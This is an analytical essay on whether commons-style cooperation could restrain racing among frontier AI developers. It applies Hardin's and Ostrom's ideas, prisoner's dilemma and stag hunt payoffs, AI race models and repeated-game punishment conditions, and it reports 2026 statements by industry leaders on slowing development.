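# Whether commons-style cooperation can restrain competition in building advanced AI

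## What a commons is, and what AI developers would be sharing

In 2026 leaders of rival AI companies said that they would slow down if the others did. Their companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time, and no single authority could order them all to slow down. Herders, fishing villages and states have long faced the same sort of problem. Everyone would do better if everyone held back, but each is tempted to carry on while the others hold back. Some of them solved it without a ruler to force them. Whether AI developers could do the same depends a good deal on how similar the situations are, and so on what, if anything, the developers share.

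### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

A commons, or common-pool resource, is a resource that many can use. It is hard to keep anyone out, and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, a review of the field, call these properties non-excludability and subtractability. Fish in the open sea have both. A sandwich is only subtractable, because its owner can refuse to share it. Listening to a weather forecast on the radio doesn't use it up, so the forecast is only non-excludable.

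The biologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where he described a pasture open to all. War, poaching and disease may keep the herds small for centuries. Once they no longer do, each herder considers what he would gain by adding one more animal. He keeps nearly all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin wrote as +1, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 and does damage worth 2 to the pasture. The owner bears 0.2 of the damage and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the ten together are 1 worse off. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals.

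Hardin was writing mainly about population growth, and he doubted that goodwill would curb it. He argued that an appeal to conscience rewards those who ignore it, because they can take what conscientious people leave, and that conscience becomes rarer over time as a result. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. People grumble about these but accept them because a voluntary tax would favour those without scruples.

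The political scientist Elinor Ostrom accepted that people ruin resources in this way but did not think it was inevitable. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) observed that neither the state nor the market had been uniformly successful at keeping resources productive, while some communities had looked after theirs reasonably well for long periods through institutions that resembled neither. She drew a set of design principles from the cases that lasted. She had found communities that escaped the tragedy and others that did not, and she wanted a theory that could distinguish between them.

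### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Ostrom's opening chapter, *Reflections on the commons* (1990), presents Hardin's pasture as a game between two herders, A and B. The meadow can feed only a limited number of animals well through a season. A herder cooperates by grazing half that number. He defects, breaking the shared restraint for his own gain, by grazing as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit. Each cell below lists A's profit first and B's second.

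| | B holds back | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A overgrazes** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A earns 11 by overgrazing and only 10 by holding back. If B overgrazes, A gets 0 by doing the same and loses 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by overgrazing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both overgraze and get 0, when both could have had 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners who can't talk to each other must each decide whether to betray the other. The bottom right cell is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the general form given by Li and colleagues, a game is a prisoner's dilemma when the temptation to defect alone (here 11) exceeds the reward for mutual restraint (10), which exceeds the punishment of mutual defection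 (0), which exceeds the sucker's payoff for holding back alone (−1).

Now change one number. Suppose the lone overgrazer earns 8 where he used to earn 11, perhaps because his neighbours stop trading with him.

| | B holds back | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −1, 8 |
| **A overgrazes** | 8, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each herder now does best to hold back if the other does, but still does best to overgraze if the other overgrazes. This creates a good equilibrium and a bad one, and which one the herders reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

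*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers then at OpenAI, offers a simple test of how much trust each game demands. A player cooperates if doing so gives the higher expected payoff, where *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) and overgrazing is worth 8*p*, so a herder should hold back if he is more than one-third sure that his neighbour will. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth the same but overgrazing is worth 11*p*, which is 1 more at every value of *p*. Even complete trust would not make holding back the better choice, so something has to change the payoffs, such as penalties or the prospect of meeting again.

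The statements of 2026 are weak evidence about which game the developers are in. An honest player in a stag hunt would say "We would slow down if the others did," but a player in a prisoner's dilemma also has good reason to say it, because the other side's restraint is worth 11 to him.

Ostrom also objected that the prisoners in games like these cannot change the rules the district attorney has set, whereas herders can meet, argue and write new ones. She thought the models were useful but dangerous as metaphors, because a writer notices that a real situation resembles the model in one or two respects and leaves the reader to assume the rest. In 1980, for example, Canada's fisheries minister described open fisheries as a machine for ruining oneself and one's neighbours, which Ostrom noted was wrong as a description of Canadian fisheries in general. Talk of an "AI commons" invites the same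 mistake, which writers can avoid by checking separately whether AI development has each property of a commons.

### What the developers might have in common

Computing power, or compute, is private property in short supply rather than a commons. Advanced chips are scarce, and a chip that one company is using cannot serve another, but the owner of a data centre can keep others out. This scarcity may even speed up development, since, as Askell and colleagues point out, a company that moves early can secure hardware, data and talent before its competitors do. Compute matters for restraint mainly because an agreement could count and cap it.

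Public trust comes closer to being a commons. If one company's model causes serious harm, people may turn against AI in general, which hurts careful companies along with careless ones. How far trust is a commons depends on whether customers can tell which companies are careful. If they can, a good safety record benefits the company that earned it and gives that company a commercial reason to be careful. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, because buyers have no good way to judge the safety of a complex model, much as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software. To the extent that customers can't tell, trust is a shared resource that any company can deplete. However, a company could maintain public trust in the industry by hiding problems as well as by fixing them.

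The remaining candidate for the shared resource is the margin between capability and safety. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety work can handle without added risk of disaster, and the margin is the distance between that threshold and what the most capable models can do. Advances in capability use up the margin, and safety research restores it. No developer can stop another from advancing, so it is hard to exclude anyone from using the margin. Subtractability, meaning that one developer's use leaves less for the others, is less clear-cut. One company's recklessly built model does not make a rival's model any less safe, but the companies share the risk of a disaster that reaches everybody, and each of them adds to it.

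Hardin described pollution as the commons in reverse, because polluters put something harmful in where herders take something out. The incentives are much the same, since a polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning up. People can fence a pasture or divide it into private plots, but they can't readily fence air and water, so Hardin saw no alternative to laws or taxes for controlling pollution. AI may resemble pollution more closely than it resembles fishing, which is a reason for caution in applying lessons from fisheries.

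With that warning, the fish stock remains the more instructive comparison, because it has a rate of regrowth that users can outrun.

| | Fish stock | Margin between capability and safety |
|---|---|---|
| What users take | Fish | Advances in capability |
| What regrows | The stock, by breeding | The margin, through safety research that someone has to pay for |
| Who suffers | Mostly the fishers | Developers, customers and people with no part in the matter |
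| When | Over several seasons, as catches shrink | Possibly late, and all at once |
| Who can see it coming | Any fisher whose nets come up light | Mainly the developers, and they only dimly |

Fish stocks regrow at a roughly predictable rate. In the standard model that Li and colleagues describe, a stock of size *B*, in waters that can hold at most *K*, grows at the rate *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate of a small population with room to spare. If *K* is 1,000 tonnes and *r* is 0.4 a year, a stock of 500 tonnes adds 100 tonnes a year, so boats can take 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. A stock of 100 tonnes adds only 36, and boats taking 100 a year would wipe it out in little more than a year. Safety research has no known growth curve like this. It depends on people, money and ideas, and could conceivably get easier as models become more capable and give researchers better things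 to study.

Fishers also get a warning from their own work, because an hour at sea brings in less as the stock falls. Ostrom reported that by 1989, catches of cod, flounder and haddock on the Georges Bank off New England were a quarter of what they had been in the 1960s. Everyone knew why, but they could not agree on what to do. An AI developer gets no such warning from its own business, because its models can improve and its sales can rise while the margin shrinks.

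The comparison is even weaker when we consider what a party loses by holding back. A fisher who stays in harbour for a season gives up that season's catch, some of it to his rivals, but he doesn't lose the whole fishery to them. A developer that holds back might lose something close to that, if the leader in AI keeps most of the gains. Askell and colleagues base their analysis on a milder assumption, that whoever comes first has an advantage. A good part of the case for pessimism depends on this assumption, but they acknowledge that it may be false, since late entrants have done better in many markets.

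Fisheries can also recover from overfishing. In the growth model, any stock above zero grows back once fishing stops, and real fisheries can recover from collapse too, though less reliably. That gives fishers a chance to fail, learn what went wrong and write better rules. AI developers might not get that chance after a sufficiently bad disaster.

Hardin's herders bear all the damage of overgrazing between them, so an agreement among the whole group takes all of that damage into account. AI developers would bear only part of the damage their systems could do, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, as Askell and colleagues note, and people who never bought the product may be among the injured. Even a perfect agreement among all the developers could therefore settle on more risk than the public would choose, although a large enough disaster would harm the developers too.

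### A first formal model of an AI commons

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) model this idea mathematically in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*. By their account, they were the first to apply evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing well, to cooperation on AI safety and ethics. They examined when researchers would follow the AI ethics guidelines then in circulation. One survey they cite found at least 84 such documents, almost all without any means of enforcement.

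The simulated population has 100 members, sorted at random into groups of equal size. A group stands for something like a laboratory or a university department. Everyone starts with an endowment of 1. Cooperators follow the guidelines and give up an amount *c*, while defectors give up nothing. A group is safe if enough of its members cooperate. Otherwise, with probability *r*, everyone in it loses a fraction *m* of the endowment. If *c* is 0.1 and *r* times *m* is 0.5, a cooperator in a safe group ends with 0.9 and a defector with 1. In a group that falls short, they can expect 0.4 and 0.5. Either way, the defector is 0.1 ahead of a cooperator in the same group. A member gains by cooperating only when the group would fall short without that contribution, in which case the member gets 0.9 instead of an expected 0.5.

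Behaviour then spreads by imitation. The model picks two people at random, and one copies the other with a probability that rises with the gap in their payoffs. With the settings LaCroix and Mohseni used, a defector whose payoff is 0.1 higher than the other person's is copied about 62 per cent of the time. Occasionally someone switches behaviour at random, which represents error or experiment.

Universal defection is stable in most of the resulting worlds, and in some it is the only stable state. In others, a mixture of cooperators and defectors is also stable, and the population spends most of its time near one or the other, depending on the parameter values. Universal cooperation prevails only in rare circumstances. Cooperation does better when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small and when people think failure is likely or grave. Only the product of *r* and *m* matters, so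 a remote catastrophe and a probable nuisance can produce the same effort. Both *r* and *m* are perceived quantities, so cooperation can fail if people underrate the danger, however real it is.

LaCroix and Mohseni were most surprised by the effect of group size. A person's choice determines the outcome in a group of one but barely affects it in a very large group, where defecting simply saves the cost of cooperating. The economist Mancur Olson had argued along similar lines in 1965 that unless a group is quite small, its members will not serve their common interest without coercion or some special inducement. He left the case of intermediate groups open and, as Ostrom recounts, defined them by how noticeable each member's actions are rather than by how many members there are.

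This result may not apply to frontier AI development, even though there are only a handful of frontier developers. The model concerns adherence to ethics guidelines and does not include the speed of development. No participant has a lead to lose, so each gives up the same amount by cooperating however many others defect. The model also assumes that people who say they will cooperate do so. The biggest problem is that each group in the model suffers only from its own failure, which is what allows good behaviour to take hold in one group and spread by example. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend many small, voluntary agreements over one universal code, and they describe their results as tentative hypotheses that need testing. Their advice seems sensible for guidelines on research conduct. But a disaster at the frontier would also harm groups that did not cause it, and a small group's own care would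 not protect it from the failures of others.

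## What a developer gains and loses by racing

Trust alone could restrain AI developers in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game they are in depends on what a developer gains by racing (developing capability as fast as possible whatever its rivals do) and what it loses if the race ends in disaster. Most models of the problem are one-shot games, in which developers choose once and nobody can reward or punish them later.

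### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

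If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. The cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* equal teams, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or take every precaution if that comes to 1 or more. If *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams stay completely safe, but five teams cut their safety to 0.4 and run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Adding teams reduces safety because each team's carelessness is less likely to matter. Greater enmity, *e*, also reduces safety by making winning more valuable, while a higher *µ* increases it because skill decides more of the race.

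Armstrong and colleagues derived formulas for three states of knowledge. With *µ* at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

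Knowledge makes things worse because teams can then see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead. To overtake a leader that is 0.3 ahead, the runner-up must choose a safety level 0.3 below the leader's. At full enmity, it will do so as long as it can still cut safety. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.3 to stay in front, which makes the risk of disaster 70 per cent. A leader that is a full point ahead can be completely safe and still stay in front.

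These patterns have exceptions. If *µ* and *e* are both 0.5, two teams run a 78 per cent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67 per cent risk when everything is public. If *µ* is 4 and *e* is 0.5, five teams with private knowledge run a slightly lower risk than two (4.0 against 4.7 per cent), because the most capable of five is unlikely to be weak enough to take risks.

The result about knowledge should not count for much against openness between developers. In the model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, so learning that a rival is close gives a developer the strongest possible incentive to cut safety. Real projects have lucky breaks and dead ends, which make a small cut in safety less valuable. The result is also about knowing how capable a rival is, while an agreement would require knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise.

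### When cooperation is rational

Armstrong and colleagues take the payoffs as given, while Askell and colleagues focus more on what could change them. They start from the rule that a company cooperates when it is sufficiently sure the others will, and derive five factors that make cooperation more likely: the company trusts its rivals to cooperate, gains a lot if everyone cooperates, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by defecting while the others cooperate, and loses a lot if everyone defects.

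A close race makes several of these factors worse at once. Defecting is more profitable when it could put a company in the lead, and each company knows that its rivals can see this too. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building advanced general AI first. If the leader believed such a promise, it would no longer face a close competitor, which makes a leader safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

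A company that visibly trusts or distrusts another gives it a reason to respond in kind. Companies can also defect by accident if they fail to foresee the consequences of a small safety budget. Askell and colleagues think one-shot games make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, since repeated play lets companies build trust and retaliate against defection. They add that very rapid progress would make the real situation more like a one-shot game.

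### More firms, or fewer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) added a budget that each firm must divide between speed and safety. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks.

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms then raises the risk. Suppose the industry has 100 units of researchers and chips. Two firms with 50 each might put 20 into speed and 30 into safety. Ten firms with 10 each, under more pressure from rivals, might put 7 into speed and 3 into safety. The industry's total investment in speed rises from 40 to 70, and the winning firm has put 3 units into safety instead of 30. These numbers are illustrative, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found changes in the same directions.

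They also identified a critical market size, above which firms race to achieve AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and a disaster costs every firm 200. Achieving AGI is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 4.8 per cent. New entrants push the risk up, and at 10 per cent the winner can expect 9 − 20 = −11. A firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −20, because it still faces the 10 per cent chance of losing 200 but can no longer win the 10. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it.

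Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms put some into safety. This complicates the case for caps on computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that if a firm could credibly commit to going slower, its rivals would slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player has no reason to reciprocate a rival's restraint.

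In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models developers who each choose how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions give a developer a better chance of winning, but the loosest choice sets the risk for everybody. A cautious developer therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them end up as loose as the most reckless one.

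A single developer would be the safest case, and two rivals are usually the most dangerous. Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and a developer's chance of winning is proportional to how loose its safety standard is. Two developers then can't keep to any standard stricter than the one at which loosening by another 1 per cent would cut the chance of survival by 0.024 per cent. For five developers the figure is 0.016 per cent, so they can keep to a stricter standard, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals.

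The models therefore give different results for mergers that stop short of a monopoly. Going from five developers to two lowers the risk in most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues considered, and consolidation can help in the model with a fixed pool, but it does harm in Polborn's. The main difference seems to be the budget, since Polborn's developers can be careful without spending anything. Safety research at the frontier takes staff and computing power, so the fixed pool is the more realistic assumption, though merged companies might not spend what they save on safety.

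### How the developer's own loss changes the game

The numbers used for the critical market size can also show when the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, no one builds AGI and each gets 0. If either races, someone builds AGI, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 10 and the other developer gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The last two columns differ only in the size of the developer's own loss from a disaster.

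| Developer A | Developer B | A's payoff if a disaster costs it 60 | A's payoff if a disaster costs it 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 3 | −11 |
| Races | Races | −1.5 | −15.5 |
| Holds back | Races | −6 | −20 |

At a loss of 60, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by racing whatever B does, and both end up at −1.5 when they could have had 0 by holding back. At a loss of 200, they face a stag hunt, because racing alone is worse than joint restraint, so A wants to hold back if B holds back and race if B races. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a loss of 90. Below 45, there is no dilemma for the developers, because each would rather that both raced than that both held back.

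Askell and colleagues' trust condition shows how hard it would be to cooperate in the stag hunt. If the loss is 200, A should hold back when it is more than 29 per cent sure that B will too, but if the loss is 1,000, being 5 per cent sure is enough.

### Whether the danger to the winner restrains it

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, bases its argument on this switch. It replies to two people who think restraint is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable because a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, argued that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build bombs without using them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. He concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance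 of doom were "well north of 50%".

According to the post, the required chance of doom depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two are equal, 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. Since Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more, the post concludes that an agreement is feasible by their own estimates.

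The formula leaves out the harm that Aschenbrenner feared a developer or a country would suffer by losing the race. According to the post, this fear cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise how much A must trust B before cooperating. Suppose that losing to a successful rival has a payoff of −50 instead of 0. With the loss from a disaster still at 200, A would have to be 71 per cent sure that B will cooperate, up from 29. Aschenbrenner's pessimism could therefore be right even if he is wrong to see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

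*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more general reply. Every player's payoff in the paper includes the loss from a catastrophe, so that loss cancels out when a player compares acting now with waiting, and it deters nobody, however large it is. The same happens in the table, where A gains 4.5 by racing when B races, whether A would lose 60 or 200 in a disaster.

The risk of disaster fully cancels out of A's decision only if the disaster would be just as likely without A. Suppose a second racer raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 12 per cent. If the loss from a disaster is 200, A gains only 0.4 by joining the race. If the loss is 300, A does better to stay out, even though B is racing. The risk also doesn't cancel for a developer deciding whether to break a restraint that everyone is keeping, because that developer would be creating the danger.

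Polborn's model gives a better reason to doubt the stag hunt. The table allows only full speed and full restraint, but a real developer could go slightly faster than agreed. Suppose both are developing slowly and one speeds up just enough to add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If disaster means a loss of 200, this lowers its expected payoff by 0.2. But if a small lead practically guarantees victory, its chance of winning 10 rises from a half to nearly one, which raises its expected payoff by almost 5. So a developer might cheat a little even if it would never start an all-out race, and its rival would have the same incentive to go a little further. Polborn showed that if small advantages are decisive enough, every developer ends up being as reckless as possible, even when winning is worth very little compared with surviving. An agreement would then need limits precise enough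 to make small breaches detectable.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, then argues that they overestimate the gains from winning and overlook how racing makes opponents more likely to race. If B would race only because A did, A should compare −1.5 from racing with 0 from holding back, so racing looks foolish even at a loss of 60.

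In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development meets all the conditions for a structural tragedy, one of which is that defecting is always more advantageous than cooperating. He cites how Russia and Ukraine have escalated drone production during their war. But a drone factory poses little danger to the country that owns it, so the drone war is weak evidence about a race that could kill the winner.

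In practice, decisions depend on how large a loss the decision-makers believe they are risking. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project to build the atomic bomb, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any chance of igniting the atmosphere. He later said he would have stopped if the odds had been above roughly three in a million. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the odds so exactly, but the cut-off implies that Compton considered the loss enormous compared with the prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects less caution with AI and warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. An executive might also accept such a risk for personal reasons. A reader of the philosophy teacher's post pointed out that someone who expects AI to cure ageing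 could see its early arrival as a matter of life and death.

### Whether there is a tragedy to avert

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the world needs slower development. A tragedy of the commons requires a gap between what suits each developer and what suits everyone, and the gap may be small. Developers would share in the harm from a disaster as well as the benefits of success, so they have their own reasons to avoid reckless speed. Some pressures also slow development, such as when politicians get credit at home for restricting chip exports or imposing tariffs while the whole world loses from slower progress. On this view, AI companies that really wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do it alone would lobby for rules that bind them all, while going as fast as they could in the meantime.

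Sharing in the disaster isn't enough to close the gap. A developer has reason to weigh only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already creating, and a small lead may make the difference between large profits and bankruptcy. The harm to outsiders matters too. Suppose that a disaster would set each of the two developers back by 40 and everyone else by 1,000. When both race, each developer can then expect to gain 0.5, while the public can expect to lose 100. The public might also gain a great deal from having AI sooner, perhaps enough to make the developers' pace too slow. Private and social interests would coincide only if the gains and losses that spill over to the public balanced, and there is no particular reason to expect that they do.

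The prediction about lobbying has partly come true. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported parts of the proposal (Mathur 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI* reported that Anthropic had also asked for permission to work with rivals on slowing some kinds of development. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such appeals are self-interested, because common rules relieve firms of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. A less flattering explanation is that the leading firms want rules that hamper their competitors. Mediafax reported that the head of the US Federal Trade Commission had urged the public to be deeply suspicious of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while asking for new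 regulation.

Other companies did the opposite. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in August that no rule should delay American models by even a month (Diario de Pernambuco, *CEO da Meta rejeita apelos para desacelerar o desenvolvimento da IA*, 2026). The developers evidently don't all see the same payoffs, which matters if the most reckless developer determines the risk.

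Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that any lab that neglects alignment (making models behave as people intend) will fall behind, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. He also wrote that a company whose system causes harm faces lawsuits. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. If he is right, caution benefits a developer whatever its rivals do, and developers don't need an agreement.

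He is probably right about faults that customers notice. An agent that books the wrong flight or leaks its user's emails will lose business, so a company may well gain by fixing such faults before release. The Muse delay fits this, although postponing a product is different from slowing capability development. Askell and colleagues accept that markets reward safety when buyers can recognise it, and they credit customers, courts and regulators together with preventing a race to the bottom in industries such as pharmaceuticals. They expect customers and courts to be weaker in AI. Customers may learn about a danger only after it has done damage, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. Customers also have little reason to punish a system that serves them well and harms someone else, and they can't punish one that does harm before it goes on sale. If one company made a sudden leap ahead,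 it could profit from its power over competitors without needing satisfied customers.

Lawsuits could in principle turn the prisoner's dilemma in the table into a stag hunt, because damages add to the developer's loss from a disaster. But a court can take only what a company owns. If losing everything would be a loss of 60 for the developer, a larger judgment can't raise that loss to 90. Liability therefore deters moderate harms best and does least to prevent the disasters that would justify slowing down.

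## How repeated dealings can sustain restraint

If courts can't penalize racing heavily enough to deter a developer, its rivals might be able to. They can't do this in a one-shot game, but real developers release one model after another and watch each other closely, so each can make its own restraint depend on what the others have done so far.

### When the threat of punishment is enough

Suppose two developers play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, a developer gets *T* for racing alone, *R* if both hold back, *P* if both race and *S* for holding back alone. The examples below use 5, 3, 1 and 0. A developer with a trigger strategy holds back until the other races, then punishes it by racing too. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, the punishment lasts for ever.

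Breaking the restraint brings a gain now and losses later, so the choice depends on the discount factor, *δ*. This number, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps for each round of delay. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 today if it comes next round and 8.1 if it comes the round after.

If both hold back for ever, each gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) today. A developer that breaks the restraint gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). As Li and colleagues show, the threat therefore works if

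*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and collecting the terms gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, the discount factor *δ* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, to sustain restraint. At 0.8, holding back is worth 15 and racing is worth 9. At 0.3, holding back is worth 4.3 and racing is worth 5.4. Ostrom's herders need a discount factor of only 0.09, because abandoning restraint would gain them 1 once and lose them 10 in every later round.

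Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Racing from the first round is still an equilibrium, so repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where trust matters again. Suppose each developer chooses between the grim trigger and racing throughout. If *δ* is 0.6, a developer should choose the trigger only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that its rival will too. If *δ* is 0.8, being 14 per cent sure is enough.

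This condition applies when the rival notices a breach after one round. If the breach stays hidden for *k* rounds, the defector gets *T* in each round before punishment starts, and restraint then requires *δᵏ* to be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With the same payoffs, *δ* must be at least 0.84 if a breach stays hidden for four rounds, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5, and at least 0.94 if it stays hidden for twelve.

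Ordinary impatience is unlikely to prevent restraint. A company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year values next month's payoff at 0.99 of today's. But future payoffs also count for less if the race may end before they arrive. If each round carries a chance *q* that someone wins for good and all these payoffs stop, a payoff next round is worth only *δ*(1 − *q*) of the same payoff now. If a round is a month and *δ* is 0.99, restraint can survive almost a 50 per cent chance each month that the race ends, provided breaches show up within a month. If breaches stay hidden for four months, it can survive a monthly chance of 15 per cent, and if they stay hidden for a year, only 5 per cent.

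These figures are fairly encouraging, but they assume that the chance of the race ending is the same whether or not anyone cheats.

### A known last round

Suppose both developers know that the tenth round is the last. Neither can punish the other afterwards for a breach in that round, so both race. Since they will race in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, neither can deter a breach in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reasoning, called backward induction, rules out cooperation however many rounds there are.

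Developers don't know when the race will end, so they can't reason backward from a known last round. But a foreseeable date after which no threat could work would undermine restraint just as a known last round would. If everyone expected, for example, that nobody could catch whoever led in two years' time, restraint could start to break down well before then.

Players may not reason this way if they commit to a single rule for the whole game. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), the game theorist Mehmet Mars Seven studied players who, if they become less faithful to the grim trigger in the last round, must become equally less faithful to it in every earlier round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such players can sustain full cooperation in any game of three rounds or more. A company with a firm public policy might resemble them for a while. But a company about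 to win the race has a strong reason to change its policy at the last moment, which Seven's assumption rules out.

### Punishing the innocent

Cooperation under a grim trigger also breaks down easily when players can't see clearly what others have done. Li and colleagues give the example of users who mistake a natural dip in a resource for cheating, setting off a permanent collapse. In AI, a company that made a lucky discovery might seem to have broken a promise to go slowly. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each round, cooperation has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty rounds, even if nobody cheats.

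Milder punishments let cooperation recover. With the payoffs used here and a *δ* of 0.9, the threat of two rounds of mutual racing is enough to deter a breach that is detected immediately. Each developer loses 2 in each round of punishment, a total of 3.4 after discounting, which exceeds the gain of 2 from the breach. If breaches stay hidden for four rounds, however, the punishment has to last eight rounds. Slow detection therefore makes false alarms more harmful, because the punishments have to be longer.

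### When one breach ends the game

The threat of punishment cannot deter a breach that leaves nobody able to punish it. Seven illustrates this with the Maas game. Two players share a resource and decide each round whether to use it sustainably or liquidate it. If both use it sustainably, each gets a modest income and the game continues. Any liquidation ends the game. If the resource is worth *g* at that point, a player who liquidates alone gets 5*g* and the other gets *g*. If both liquidate, each gets 2*g*.

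In Seven's main example, the resource grows forever, but by a smaller percentage each round. Eventually, another round of growth isn't worth waiting for, even to a patient player who is sure that the other will wait. Both players can foresee this. A player who expects the other to liquidate next round does better by liquidating now and getting 5*g* than by waiting and getting 2*g* of a slightly larger resource. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the only strategy pair that remains an equilibrium after every possible history, both players liquidate in the first round and get about 5.4 each. If *δ* is 0.99, they could each have had more than 100 billion by waiting about 2,475 rounds.

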